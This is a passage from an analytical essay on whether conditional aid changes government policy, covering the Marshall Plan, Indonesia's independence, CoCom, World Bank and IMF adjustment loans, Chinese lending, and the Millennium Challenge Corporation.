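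DeLong and Eichengreen made the main argument for the conditions in a 1991 paper whose title calls the Plan history's most successful structural adjustment program. Such programs give aid in return for market reforms, as World Bank loans began to do in the 1980s. DeLong and Eichengreen agree that the aid was too small to have sped up recovery much by financing investment or easing shortages. In their view, it mattered because the conditions pushed governments to balance budgets, free prices and open up trade, which left Europe's mixed economies relying more on markets and less on controls than they otherwise would have.

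This is difficult to test because no group of similar countries received the money without the conditions. The strongest support comes from cases where the United States reserved money for one specific act. European governments had been trading under bilateral deals because their currencies were not convertible, and the ECA wanted a common system for settling payments. Congress set aside funds for that purpose alone at the ECA's request. The European Payments Union began work in 1950, with $350 million from the United States to start it and another $100 million to carry it through early difficulties. The union could not have opened without an American contribution, and in this case the offer seems to have changed what governments did.

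The evidence on trade policy is less clear. OEEC members had removed half of their quota restrictions on imports by the end of 1949, three-quarters by February 1951, and 90 percent by 1955, several years after the aid had ended. Governments that were lowering barriers only to keep receiving aid would have had reason to stop, or to raise them again, once it ended.

Several reforms also began before governments had any aid to lose. The French government adopted Monnet's plan in January 1947, and Luigi Einaudi's credit squeeze stopped Italian inflation that autumn. In West Germany the occupying powers introduced the new currency themselves in 1948, as there was no independent government whose compliance they needed to win with aid. The Congressional Research Service judges that American officials could do little to sway governments that firmly disagreed with the United States, for example over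 control of their exchange rates.

So the aid probably did most for governments that already leaned towards the reforms but feared the political consequences. A finance minister could cut a deficit while American grants kept food in the shops, so voters would suffer less. In the previous section's model, the aid lowered the compliance cost, c. This may have decided some close arguments inside cabinets. Helping a willing government is also much easier than getting one to do what it opposes.

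### The Dutch in Indonesia

The United States asked the Netherlands, a Marshall Plan recipient, to give up Indonesia, a colony it valued highly. Nationalists had proclaimed a republic there in August 1945, and the returning Dutch would not accept full independence. By a 1945 estimate, the colony had contributed almost 14 percent of Dutch national income before the war. In April 1947 the Dutch prime minister, Louis Beel, warned that leaving Indonesia would bankrupt the Netherlands. The Dutch army attacked the republic that July, a month after Marshall's speech, and again in December 1948.

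The United States first applied pressure through the Indonesian colony's separate allocation of Marshall aid, shortly before the second attack. Lovett (1948) reports in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Consulate General at Batavia* that on 10 December the ECA told a Dutch representative that a new $74 million allotment was not a commitment, and that it would carefully review any part meant for Indonesia. The Australian embassy in Washington told the Department of External Affairs (1948) in Canberra that the ECA had also quietly stopped approving the colony's purchases, which had been running at over $5 million a week. The attack went ahead, and on 22 December the ECA publicly announced the suspension. The embassy's next cable to the department quoted the announcement's assurance that aid to the Netherlands itself would continue.

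The suspension cost the Dutch very little. The ECA had already approved about $61 million of the $64 million allotted to Indonesia, and those goods kept arriving. The programme for the Netherlands was worth about seventeen times the Indonesian allotment in total. Van der Eng (1988), in *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49*, concluded from Dutch cabinet minutes and American diplomatic papers that neither the offer of aid in 1947 nor the apparent threat in 1948 had kept the Dutch government from using force.

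The threat became more serious in early 1949, when Senator Owen Brewster proposed an amendment to cut off Marshall aid to the Netherlands. The administration opposed the amendment, but Dean Acheson, Marshall's successor as secretary of state, used it as leverage when the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, visited on 31 March. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949), Acheson told Stikker that Americans saw the Dutch as aggressors and that this put the economic aid they received in serious danger. He added that without a settlement in Indonesia there was "no chance whatever" of Congress paying for military supplies to the Netherlands.

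Stikker replied that the Dutch government might then have to reconsider signing the North Atlantic Treaty, due within days. Each side was threatening to withhold something that both wanted. The Dutch ambassador, Eelco van Kleffens, said the Dutch could understand reasonable conditions on aid that applied to every recipient. Acheson answered that the difficulty came from hard political facts and had little to do with principle.

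Acheson pointed to Congress, which let him make a threat without taking responsibility for it. But Stikker had already taken an earlier warning about military aid as pressure over Indonesia, as Douglas (1949) describes in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, was worried enough that he planned to tell the Dutch the Americans were merely stating a fact. A threat of this kind is more believable than one from the executive alone, because a foreign minister cannot win over a whole legislature. It also concerned weapons the Dutch had not yet received, and withholding a first shipment is easier than stopping food and fuel that an ally already relies on.

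Stikker signed the treaty on 4 April. Talks with the republic resumed, its government returned to Yogyakarta, and the two sides reached an agreement at The Hague in November. In a note handed to Acheson on 23 December (Truman Library, 1949), van Kleffens announced that both parties had ratified the agreement and that sovereignty would pass to Indonesia on the 27th.

The Dutch were under pressure from several sides, although some historians have said that Marshall aid forced them out. In January the United Nations Security Council had demanded that they restore the republican government. Their army could capture towns but could not end the guerrilla war. And in February, before Acheson's warning, an American diplomat in The Hague told the State Department (1949) that the latest Dutch proposals were Stikker's "utmost effort" to comply with the resolution, given the resistance within the coalition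 and parliament. Stikker was already trying to move the government, and after the warning he could also tell colleagues about the consequences of delay.

Dutch officials also changed their minds about what they would lose if Indonesia became independent. Hans Hirschfeld, who ran the Marshall programme for the Dutch government, argued in early 1949 that the Netherlands no longer needed political control to protect its investments. *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49*, the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's summary of van der Eng's article, explains that an independent Indonesia could guarantee Dutch property and the transfer of profits, while the Netherlands would no longer bear the cost of rebuilding the colony. The settlement largely followed that logic. Indonesia took on substantial colonial debts, and profits continued to flow to the Netherlands until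 Indonesians seized the Dutch firms in 1957.

The aid suspended in December 1948 therefore explains almost nothing about the settlement. The danger of losing much more, including weapons that Congress had yet to approve, probably made the settlement come sooner. That danger probably would not have been enough if Hirschfeld had still thought, as Beel did in 1947, that leaving Indonesia meant bankruptcy.

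### Aid and the embargo

Marshall aid was tied to export controls from the beginning. The law that created the programme directed the ECA to withhold goods from a recipient that would use them to make products for Eastern Europe that the United States would not export there itself. *Contrasting US and German Attitudes to Soviet Trade, 1917–91* (Seppain, 1992) finds a close link throughout 1947–53 between American export controls and Congress's willingness to approve the aid. Members of Congress did not want to rebuild Western European factories that would then supply the Soviet army.

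The United States and its European allies agreed that the Soviet Union should not get weapons, but they disagreed about machine tools, ships, metals and other goods with both military and civilian uses. According to Bown (2023), the European allies feared economic losses and argued that they could not afford to cut off trade with their next-door neighbours. The United States had little to lose because it did little business with Eastern Europe.

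In late 1949 the United States and its main Western European allies agreed to set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, a distant forerunner of today's chip controls. CoCom started work in Paris in January 1950. It had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Its members met in private, agreed unanimously on lists of goods to ban or limit, and enforced the lists through their own licensing offices. Any government could therefore block an addition to the lists, or interpret existing items leniently when one of its own firms had a contract at stake.

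Many members of Congress thought this too weak. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act after Representative Laurie Battle, required the president to end all military, economic and financial aid to a country that knowingly allowed prohibited goods to reach the Soviet bloc. The act made no exception for arms and nuclear materials, but it let the president continue aid to a country that allowed shipments of other strategic goods if ending the aid would "clearly be detrimental to the security of the United States".

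The exception soon became the normal outcome. On 7 July 1952 a Danish shipyard delivered a 13,000-ton tanker to the Soviet Union, and the law required President Truman to decide whether to continue aid to Denmark, as he explained in a letter (Truman Library, 1952). He continued it. In a second letter, dated 30 December (Truman Library, 1952), he listed this case with two others in which aid had continued, after the Netherlands sent oil-drilling equipment to Poland and Italy sent a grinding machine to Romania. All three cases involved earlier commitments by the countries. The second letter granted further exceptions to Britain, France and Italy. Apparently no later president cut off a country's aid under the act either.

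Most allies maintained a long embargo list for several years at real cost to their exporters, and the exceptions involved a small number of old contracts. Under the previous section's model, an ally that cared only about keeping its aid would have sold whatever it liked. The Americans could easily detect breaches, since governments themselves told them about many of the shipments, but there was almost no chance that they would withhold aid in response.

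One explanation is that the threat worked without being carried out. *Economic Statecraft during the Cold War* argues roughly this, saying that European countries reluctantly imposed bans similar to the American ones because they had to in order to keep receiving Marshall aid. A minister in Copenhagen or Rome could not have been sure in 1951 that Truman would make an exception. Like Acheson, American negotiators also had the advantage of being able to say that they understood the allies' difficulties but that Congress might not.

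The political scientist Michael Mastanduno is sceptical of the coercive account. In *Trade as a strategic weapon*, Mastanduno (1988) finds that officials could impose a near-total embargo on American firms but had to bargain over every item with allies that were receiving billions of dollars in American aid. This is close to the reverse of the common view that the American government was weak at home, where private interests could get their way, and powerful abroad. Officials were also reluctant to use the aid as leverage, because it was meant to make those allies strong enough to resist the Soviet Union.

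The timing supports Mastanduno. The historian Tor Egil Førland's *Cold Economic Warfare*, the most detailed account of CoCom's early years, describes an open confrontation over policy in 1950, followed by a "conversion" of the Europeans in 1950–51. The conversion came when Marshall aid was already shrinking, and mostly before the Battle Act became law in October 1951. If aid had been the main reason for compliance, the Europeans should have been most accommodating in 1948 and 1949, when they were receiving the most aid and needed it most. By late 1950, however, North Korea had invaded the South, and Western European governments had begun to think that a Soviet attack on them was possible.

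Aid may still have played a part, because military assistance was growing as economic assistance fell. After the invasion, European governments wanted American weapons and troops as well as dollars, so they had strong reason to avoid a dispute over exports such as ball bearings. It is hard to separate their fear of the Soviet Union from their fear of losing American protection, because the invasion increased both at the same time.

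The embargo also had limits that the aid never removed. Førland (1991) argues in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* that if Western leaders believed the Soviet Union was bent on expansion, the logical policy was to stop trading with Eastern Europe altogether. Western European governments kept trading, probably because they feared the political and economic consequences of stopping.

Stalin died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea stopped that July. European exporters wanted their customers back, and in February 1954 the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, publicly called for a much shorter embargo list. President Eisenhower's administration resisted some of the cuts but also doubted that so wide an embargo was worth the quarrels it caused. In August CoCom removed roughly half the controlled items. The Battle Act was still in force, and several members were still receiving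 American military aid. The allies therefore faced much the same legal threat as when they had accepted the strict embargo, but they were less frightened and negotiated a looser one.

### Why the circumstances favoured the United States

The United States was mostly dealing with governments that wanted it to succeed. They feared the same adversary, and several feared losing power to Communist parties at home. This fits well with Drezner's finding that inducements work more easily between friends than between adversaries. The record therefore provides little evidence about whether similar aid could persuade a hostile government to restrain itself.

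The recipients were also able to carry out what they had promised, because they had tax offices, central banks, engineers and experience of running industrial economies. In Italy, well-managed autonomous public boards, inherited in part from the fascist period, took charge of distributing the aid. This capacity varied between countries. *Implementing the Marshall Plan* (2014) examines Greece, Italy, Turkey and West Germany, which had each presented American specialists with unusual difficulties, and notes that all four had "economic miracles" in the 1950s. But the ECA also watched its recipients more closely than most later donors have, with a mission in every participating country and a regional office of 600 people in Paris.

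No other country could have matched Marshall aid. In 1948 the United States was the only large source of dollars, and of much of the food and machinery that dollars bought. The Soviet Union had been badly damaged by the war and was taking resources out of Eastern Europe. A government that turned down the aid could import less and recover more slowly, or borrow a little from the new World Bank. Trade with the Soviet bloc was the nearest thing to a competing benefit, and it was the issue on which the allies resisted the United States most.

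The Soviet government also kept out the states that were least likely to comply. Marshall's offer was formally open to all of Europe, and Britain and France invited the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to discuss it in Paris. According to CVCE (2011), Molotov refused any international control and opposed economic aid for Germany. The Soviet Union also objected that revealing its economic plans would infringe its sovereignty. It then pressed its satellites to stay out. Czechoslovakia had accepted an invitation to the next conference but withdrew after its leaders met Stalin in Moscow.

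Congress might well have rejected the programme if the Soviet Union had joined, since many members already thought it was a waste of money. A Soviet-backed coup in Prague in February 1948 helped win them over. The Senate passed the bill by 69 votes to 17 in March, and the House followed by 329 to 74.

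## World Bank and IMF loans for policy reform since 1980

In 1980 the World Bank, which until then had mainly financed projects such as roads and dams, began lending to poorer countries on condition that they change their economic policies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot pay for their imports or service their debts, had long set conditions and now set many more. Many of the borrowing governments did not want the reforms, whereas the Marshall Plan mostly paid governments for reforms they were already inclined to make. The loans are therefore a harder test of whether money can get governments to change policy. On the whole they failed to do so, but the lenders rarely withheld the money, so there is little evidence on whether a credible threat to withhold it would have worked.

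### How an adjustment loan worked

Lenders turned to policy reform partly because project lending had disappointed them. If a donor paid for a road that the government would have built anyway, the government could spend what it saved on something else. Projects also tended to fail in badly run economies. In *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality* (2001), Paul Collier, then director of the World Bank's research group, bluntly describes the theory behind the new loans: "donors would buy policy change with their aid".

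*Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez, 2015) describes a procedure for structural adjustment loans that began with a negotiated list of reforms. The government might agree to cut its deficit, devalue its currency, sell state companies or lower tariffs. Some items were prior actions, which the government had to complete before the Bank's board would approve the loan. The Bank then often paid in instalments, called tranches, and could attach further conditions to each. If a review found that the government had missed a condition, the board could withhold the tranche or waive the condition and pay anyway. The list might also include benchmarks, which marked progress but did not necessarily delay payment if missed. IMF programmes have a similar cycle of instalments, reviews and waivers.

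With a prior action, the lender pays only after the borrower has completed a single reform step, and the later tranches extend this arrangement over a year or two. After the last tranche, the lender can withhold only the next loan.

The average World Bank loan in Africa had 6.5 conditions in 1980 and 36.5 in 1988. A $150 million loan to Algeria in 1995 had 77. The African average stayed at 20 or more in almost every year until 2007, then fell to 7.6 by 2013. *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality* (2020) describes this fall as a retreat from a widely criticised programme. Since it reformed its lending in 2005, the Bank has relied mainly on prior actions, which are steps a government must take before it receives the money.

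### Kenya's grain market

Kenya was an early borrower. A state board bought and sold maize, the staple food, and the government restricted private trade in it. According to Meilink's *Maize Marketing in Kenya, 1976-1996*, the rising cost of such schemes led the World Bank and the IMF to make freer grain markets a central part of adjustment programmes across Africa. President Daniel arap Moi's government had political reasons to keep its controls, because they let it set the price of food and decide who could trade it.

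According to Collier, the World Bank paid Kenya five times within 15 years for the same agricultural reform. Collier does not name the reform, but the grain market fits the description, because the government loosened its controls and then tightened them several times. The reform required the government to keep the market open, but once the money had arrived, the government lost nothing by reimposing the controls, and it could then offer to lift them again in return for another loan.

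Swamy, who evaluated the lending to Kenya for the World Bank, found that the Bank released loan instalments when Kenya had met conditions in letter but not in spirit. The Bank had attached too many conditions to each loan, partly for political reasons, and many were vague or based on outdated information. Swamy also suggested that generous aid may have helped Kenya put off reforming its civil service and selling state companies, including the grain board. Trade liberalisation went better in the second half of the 1980s, after the Bank learned from earlier mistakes.

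*Kenya's reform experience*, a study from a Kenyan policy institute, concludes that Kenya achieved little until the comprehensive reforms of the 1990s. In November 1991, donors meeting in Paris suspended new aid over corruption and political repression. President Moi legalised opposition parties the following month, and the government freed the trade in maize at the end of 1993. The suspension probably influenced these decisions, though Moi also faced protests at home and a deepening economic crisis.

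Other countries had records similar to Kenya's. Collier reports that the same condition appeared in seven of the Bank's eight successive policy papers for Malawi. Pakistan received 22 adjustment loans between 1970 and 1997, all of which required a smaller budget deficit, and Berlinschi (2014) notes that the deficit stayed at 7 percent of national product throughout. Of the twenty countries that took the most adjustment loans in the 1980s and 1990s, none achieved both reasonable growth and sound economic policies. Countries that reform successfully stop needing such loans, so one would expect repeat borrowers to have worse records, but it is still hard to see why the lenders kept making loans after the earlier ones had failed.

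### Whether the lender's effort mattered

*What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) is the best-known statistical test. It covers 220 reform programmes in 67 countries, supported by World Bank loans completed between 1980 and 1995. It measures success by the verdict of the Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the board and not to the managers who make the loans. The department judged whether reform had happened, not just whether the government had met the listed conditions. In the sample with nearly complete data, the department rated 65 of 182 programmes (36 percent) as failures.

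Dollar and Svensson could predict three-quarters of the verdicts on whether reform programs succeeded from domestic politics alone. Elected governments succeeded more often, while unstable governments and those long in power succeeded less often. With other factors at their averages, a newly elected government had about a 95 percent chance of success, compared with about 65 percent for an authoritarian leader who had ruled for 13 years.

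Successful and failed loans looked much the same, averaging about $155 million and 45 conditions in both groups. The main difference was that Bank staff spent 101 weeks supervising the average failure and 69 weeks supervising the average success. Staff naturally spend more time on a programme that is going wrong, so this doesn't mean that supervision did harm. Dollar and Svensson therefore looked only at differences in effort that were unrelated to the prospects for reform, such as the extra staff time the Bank gives to small and poor countries and its more thorough preparation of loans in some regions. These differences in effort had no detectable relationship with success.

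They conclude that donors should "identify reformers not … create them". Their results on politics support this fairly well, but their result on the Bank's effort is weaker than it sounds. Programmes that the Bank had prepared more thoroughly did better in the simple comparison, and the corrected estimates are so imprecise that they can't rule out a benefit of the same size.

The study also can't show what would have happened if the Bank had enforced its conditions, because the Bank paid out almost all the loans in full. Dollar and Svensson point out that it didn't compare reforms with and without loans. They mention the economist Jeffrey Sachs's argument that a committed government still needs money to keep voters on its side while reforms take effect. Nearly every modern reform programme has had financial aid, so his argument is hard to test.

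Case studies also suggest that reform depended mainly on domestic politics. Tony Killick's 1998 book on aid and policy change concluded that governments mostly reformed when they thought it served their own interests, and that donors' rewards seldom outweighed domestic politics. Collier cites a study of ten African countries in which no lasting reform began with an aid package. Governments started the lasting reforms themselves, often in response to a crisis. There is also little evidence that the IMF's conditions make its programmes more likely to succeed.

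Collier adds that the money could even delay reform. A government running out of foreign currency has to change something. A loan rewards it for reforming but also relieves the crisis that made reform urgent, and Collier thinks the relief usually had the larger effect in badly run economies. The bargaining also did damage, because governments exaggerated how painful each reform would be in order to raise its price, and even sincere reformers looked reluctant to investors. One African president, annoyed by donors' complaints about political rights, threatened to reverse the country's economic reforms unless the donors stopped complaining.

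Loan conditions had some use once a government had chosen to reform. A finance minister could commit publicly to two or three vital changes, and officials would know which ones mattered. Longer lists made those priorities less clear. Dollar and Svensson likewise think a loan could help a sincere government commit itself to reform, but investors had little reason to believe the commitment when a third of programmes failed and lenders usually paid out anyway.

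### Why the lenders kept paying

In 1992 the World Bank found that borrowers had met about half of their loan conditions, but it had released nearly all of the money. Berlinschi quotes these figures and the economist Axel Dreher's observation that the Bank almost never cancelled a programme. This makes q, the chance of withholding after a breach, very small in the earlier inequality for the price of compliance.

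Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, examined about 200 adjustment programmes and found that payment did not depend on how much the government had reformed. One explanation, according to Svensson, is that donors usually decide how much each country will get before they decide whether to release it. Suppose a manager has $150 million set aside for Kenya. If Kenya breaks its promises, the manager can pay anyway or explain to the board why the money has not been spent, and unspent money may mean a smaller budget next year. A former chief economist of the Swedish aid agency, quoted by Dollar and Svensson, said that most of the people responsible will have changed jobs by the time anyone evaluates the results.

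Svensson proposes committing one sum to a group of countries and dividing it according to how well each performs. The manager could then withhold money from Kenya without wasting it, by giving it to Ghana. Comparing neighbours would also help the donor tell bad policy from bad luck, such as a drought that hit all of them. However, the recipients could collude, and managers might well resist the change because they would lose some of their discretion. Later programmes that reward countries after they meet a standard apply a similar idea.

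Donors are also reluctant to hurt poor people. If a government breaks its promises and the donor cuts off the money, hospitals may close while the ministers stay in office. The government can therefore expect the donor to relent. *When is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?* (1997), an earlier paper by Svensson, suggests that everyone, perhaps including the recipient, might be better off if donors delegated part of the aid budget to an international agency that cared less about poverty. It would be hard to get a development agency to adopt this uncomfortable proposal.

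The World Bank also had an interest in being repaid, and a country that loses its next tranche is less likely to repay the last one. Collier cites evidence that payments to a country depended more on how indebted it was than on whether it had kept its promises.

Companies that do business with the borrower also want the money released. Ravi Kanbur, who represented the World Bank in Ghana in the early 1990s, came under pressure from many sides, including private companies, to release a suspended loan installment (Villanger 2003). Malik and Stone looked for such influence across World Bank projects from 1994 to 2013 and found that the Bank paid out faster than a project's performance justified when large multinationals worked as contractors. They found no sign that these companies improved the projects.

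Politically useful borrowers also got easier terms. Randall Stone's 2004 study of IMF lending in Africa found that the Fund enforced its conditions less strictly on countries with influence over the United States and other powerful members. In 2009, Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found that countries were more likely to get IMF programmes while they held a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council. They also found some evidence that these countries got fewer conditions.

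A 2009 study by Christopher Kilby, which Hernandez summarises, shows that the World Bank did sometimes enforce its conditions. Borrowers that broke them or managed their economies badly received less money, but only if they were not political allies of the United States. So the Bank could withhold at least some money when the United States, its largest shareholder, had no reason to object. This qualifies Svensson's finding, which averages across US allies and other borrowers.

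The World Bank may favour America's friends even without a diplomatic deal. In *Pleasing the Principal*, Clark and Dolan (2020) compare two explanations for lighter loan conditions. Either powerful states trade them for favours, or Bank staff write them for America's friends on their own initiative. Their evidence fits the second explanation better. If they are right, a rule against political interference would do little, because staff would favour these countries without being pressed to.

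### Conditions that a government could meet on paper

Better monitoring would not have helped much with Pakistan's deficit, because the figure was published and anyone could see that it had not fallen. The lenders failed to enforce their conditions, and they were also asking for spending cuts or taxes that successive governments did not want. Zambia's inflation was just as visible, and it was above 40 percent in almost every year from 1985 to 1996 despite repeated loans.

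Kenya's grain market reform was partly a failure of measurement. A government can publish a decree that frees private trade while the police go on stopping lorries full of maize, and if the loan condition requires only the decree, the government has met it. Dollar and Svensson saw the same problem in their data, so they preferred to judge whether reform had happened overall rather than count the conditions met.

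Overall judgements can be biased too. Malik and Stone found inflated evaluations of projects with large multinational contractors, and suspect that Bank staff colluded in them. Competition between lenders is a newer source of bias. Since China launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016, the World Bank has given systematically higher ratings to its own projects in the countries that founded the new bank. Raising a rating is an easy way to do a country a favour, and other borrowers are unlikely to notice. Dollar and Svensson treated the ratings as a neutral measure of success for an earlier period, but later researchers should be careful about doing the same.

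### China as another lender

After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank offered to help pay for reconstruction if the government freed its markets, published more about its finances and stopped borrowing against future oil sales. Angola made some market reforms but hardly any progress on transparency. China then offered a $2 billion loan secured on oil, repayable over 17 years at 1.5 percentage points above a standard market interest rate. Angola took it, and by 2010 Chinese commitments had reached about $14.5 billion. After 2011, Egypt's government similarly turned down a $3 billion loan from the IMF and the World Bank and accepted an unconditional $1 billion grant from Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

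In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a minerals-for-infrastructure deal with Chinese companies worth $9.2 billion, about 90 percent of its national product. Signing it would have disqualified the country from large-scale debt relief by the World Bank, the IMF and Western donors, so the government shrank the deal and dropped the requirement to pledge mining assets as collateral. China could offer new loans on easier terms, but only the Western lenders could cancel the debts the Congo owed them.

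Hernandez tested whether the World Bank attaches fewer conditions to its loans when it faces such competition. The data cover 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013, though the figures on Chinese aid start in 2000. Countries that received more Chinese aid got World Bank loans with fewer conditions the following year. Aid from the main Western donors did not have this effect, and since 2000 countries that received more French or British aid have got loans with more conditions.

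The size of the effect is uncertain. The abstract of the published version, Hernandez (2017), reports 15 percent fewer conditions for each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. At that rate, an increase of ten percentage points would remove four-fifths of the conditions, which is not believable. The working paper instead reports 16 percent fewer conditions when Chinese aid grows about 2.7 times (one log point). Even that is probably too high. The underlying estimate is −0.15, and the estimates beside it, such as −13 for national income per head, make sense only as changes in the number of conditions. On that reading, 2.7 times as much Chinese aid removes about 0.15 of a condition from the average loan, or 1 to 2 percent of the total. A country that went from no Chinese aid to a large programme would see a bigger change.

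The study has other limits. Its figures on Chinese aid came from media reports because China does not publish full records. The effect was statistically significant only in low-income countries, though Hernandez had expected middle-income countries to bargain harder. It also disappeared in one version of the analysis. Finally, counting conditions gives a minor filing requirement the same weight as the sale of a national airline.

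Later research is divided on whether Chinese aid affected how strict the World Bank's conditions were. Clark and Dolan found no effect, but Maroof, in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, found one, particularly in Africa. *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality* found that the mix of topics in the Bank's conditions depends far more on the year of the loan than on the borrower, so China's influence on any one country's terms is likely to be modest.

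*Negotiating over Transparency* may explain some of the disagreement. An authoritarian government will push hardest against conditions that threaten its hold on power. McLean examined 807 World Bank projects approved between 2004 and 2017. Countries that voted with China at the United Nations and had more Chinese projects accepted fewer conditions overall, and fewer on public administration and public spending. A typical step away from China in voting was associated with 1.1 more conditions on public administration, compared with an average of 2.1 among projects that had any such conditions. Countries that voted with the United States also got lighter conditions. The strictest terms therefore seem to go to countries that neither power is courting.

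These results are correlations, and governments may be drawn to China because they already dislike transparency. But the results fit the earlier model, in which a rival offer increases what a provider must offer to win compliance. They also suggest that the provider may respond by asking for less, and could first drop the demands the recipient dislikes most.

### Aid and democracy after the Cold War

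The best evidence that conditions can work comes from political reform. Thad Dunning's 2004 study of sub-Saharan Africa found that aid was associated with small improvements in democracy after the Cold War but not during it. During the Cold War, an African government that lost Western aid could turn to the Soviet Union, and Western governments were afraid of driving it to do so. When the Soviet Union stopped competing, the threat to withhold aid became credible. McLean cites later work which found that donors also enforced their conditions better and spent more on promoting democracy after the Cold War.

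Kenya's experience in 1991 fits this account, but much of Africa also had fiscal crises and mass protests around that time, and had the example of Eastern Europe. Any of these could have pushed governments towards elections without help from donors.

In 2017, Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov found a way to separate the effects of aid from other influences on the recipient country. The presidency of the Council of the European Union rotates among member states on a schedule fixed in advance. A country is allocated considerably more aid when its former colonial ruler holds the presidency while the EU is drawing up its budget. Because the schedule is unrelated to events in the recipient country, the extra aid is close to random. Carnegie and Marinov found that this aid improved both human rights and democracy.

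They attribute the improvement to the conditions attached to the aid. They can't confirm this directly, because the rotation changed the amount of money but not the conditions, so they rely on the timing of events and on qualitative evidence. The gains faded after the extra aid ended, as one would expect if governments behaved better to get the money.

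## Rewards for meeting a standard first: the Millennium Challenge Corporation and EU enlargement

Adjustment lenders mostly paid governments for promises and then found it hard to stop paying. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency set up in 2004, and the European Union, when it admits new members, instead make a state qualify before it gets the main reward. Both got some governments to reform, mainly those that were close to the standard and had leaders who wanted to meet it. They had less influence once a state had qualified.

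### How a country qualifies for MCC money

President George W. Bush announced the new agency in 2002 and promised it $5 billion a year on top of existing aid. It grades poorer countries on a scorecard of indicators compiled by outside bodies such as the World Bank. The indicators fall under three headings: ruling justly, investing in people and economic freedom. On most of them, a country passes by scoring above the median for countries with similar incomes. At first there were 16 indicators. A country had to pass half of those under each heading, and it had to pass the one on control of corruption.

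According to MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a country must now pass at least 11 of 22 indicators, reach a fixed minimum on personal freedom, and pass either the control of corruption indicator or a new one on government accountability. The Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards* calls the end of the separate corruption test the most significant change. Critics had long complained that too much depended on surveys of how corrupt a country seemed.

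Using a median as the standard makes recipients compete, much as Svensson proposed for the World Bank. It also means that a government can improve and still fail because other governments improved faster.

A country that passes may be offered a compact, a five-year grant programme that typically pays for roads, power lines or schools. The MCC had completed 34 compacts by September 2025, at a cost of $11.4 billion. The first 20 averaged 6 percent of the recipient's annual national product, and Lesotho's was worth 23 percent. Countries that narrowly miss the standard can get a smaller threshold programme.

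Passing the scorecard does not guarantee a compact, because the MCC's board chooses among the countries that pass. Liberia passed 12 of the 22 indicators, as allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reports, despite poor results on child health and girls' schooling. The MCC is still studying whether a second Liberian compact would benefit the United States by supporting the mining of critical minerals. The scorecard doesn't measure that benefit, and Liberia's government can do little to change it through reform.

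### Whether governments reformed to qualify

Johnson and Zajonc (2006), in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?*, compared countries poor enough to qualify for MCC aid with countries too rich to qualify. Allowing for general trends, they found that potential recipients improved 25 percent more indicators after the MCC was created than before. They found no increase in economic growth and no improvement in control of corruption, the one indicator that every country had to pass. The data ended in 2004, the agency's first year, and the comparison assumes that poorer and richer countries would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

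Later data gave a more favourable result on corruption. Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2011), in *Does Conditionality Work?*, reasoned that the reward should matter most to countries just below the median, which could pass with modest effort. They compared the 14 candidates in the second-lowest quarter with 48 others, using an index on which a higher score means less perceived corruption and the standard deviation across all countries is 1. Between 2000 and 2002, the 14 lost 0.12 points while the others gained 0.04. Over the next two years, before the MCC had paid anyone, the 14 gained 0.09 and the others lost 0.03. The trend for the 14 therefore improved by about 0.27 relative to the others. Over four-year periods the effect was 0.36, roughly the gap between Uganda and Nigeria in 2007.

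Countries far below the median showed no reliable response, probably because they had little chance of passing. Those just above it did not seem to work harder to stay there.

The effect also faded. Öhler and colleagues still report an effect of 0.14 for 2006–08, but in those years the 14 gained only 0.02 and the others 0.03. That estimate comes entirely from the 14's poor results before 2002. By 2006–08, the reward looked less certain. The first compact did not take effect until July 2005, and the agency's budget for 2010 was $1.1 billion instead of the promised $5 billion.

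With only 14 countries, one unusual case can also make a large difference. Without the Solomon Islands, the four-year effect falls from 0.36 to 0.24. An Australian-led mission arrived there in 2003 to restore order after years of conflict, and it probably did more for the country's score than the hope of an MCC grant.

*When do governments trade domestic reforms for external rewards?* (Parks and Davis, 2019), the study with the widest coverage, follows 118 countries from 2004 to 2010 and compares governments that responded to the MCC's standards with those that did not. In a summary for Brookings, *Where has the Millennium Challenge Corporation succeeded and failed to incentivize reform*, Parks reports evidence that 45 of them, or 38 percent, reformed in response to the standards. Reform was more likely where the president or prime minister had shown interest in qualifying and a team of officials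 had the authority to make changes. The MCC seems to have helped reformers overcome opponents at home, as the Marshall Plan sometimes did.

The study has no comparison group of countries that were ineligible for the money, so it is better at showing which governments responded than how much they would have reformed anyway. Parks had also worked at the MCC, though the results are not especially flattering to it. Countries that regularly voted with the United States at the United Nations were less likely to reform, most likely because they expected American money either way.

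### Losing a compact

The MCC has been more willing than the World Bank to withhold money, at least after a dramatic breach. It suspended Yemen in 2005 for slipping on several indicators. The Foreign Service Journal (2013) reports that it cancelled Mali's aid after the 2012 coup and paused funding for Armenia and Nicaragua over arrests of journalists and opposition members, among other lapses.

Nicaragua signed a compact worth $175 million in 2005. After local elections in November 2008 that the opposition called fraudulent, the MCC suspended part of the compact and then cancelled about $62 million. President Daniel Ortega did not rerun the elections. Venezuela was providing Nicaragua with several hundred million dollars a year, mostly through cheap oil finance, and did not ask for fair elections in return. Ortega could therefore do without the American money, and he might have lost control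 of the cities if he had conceded.

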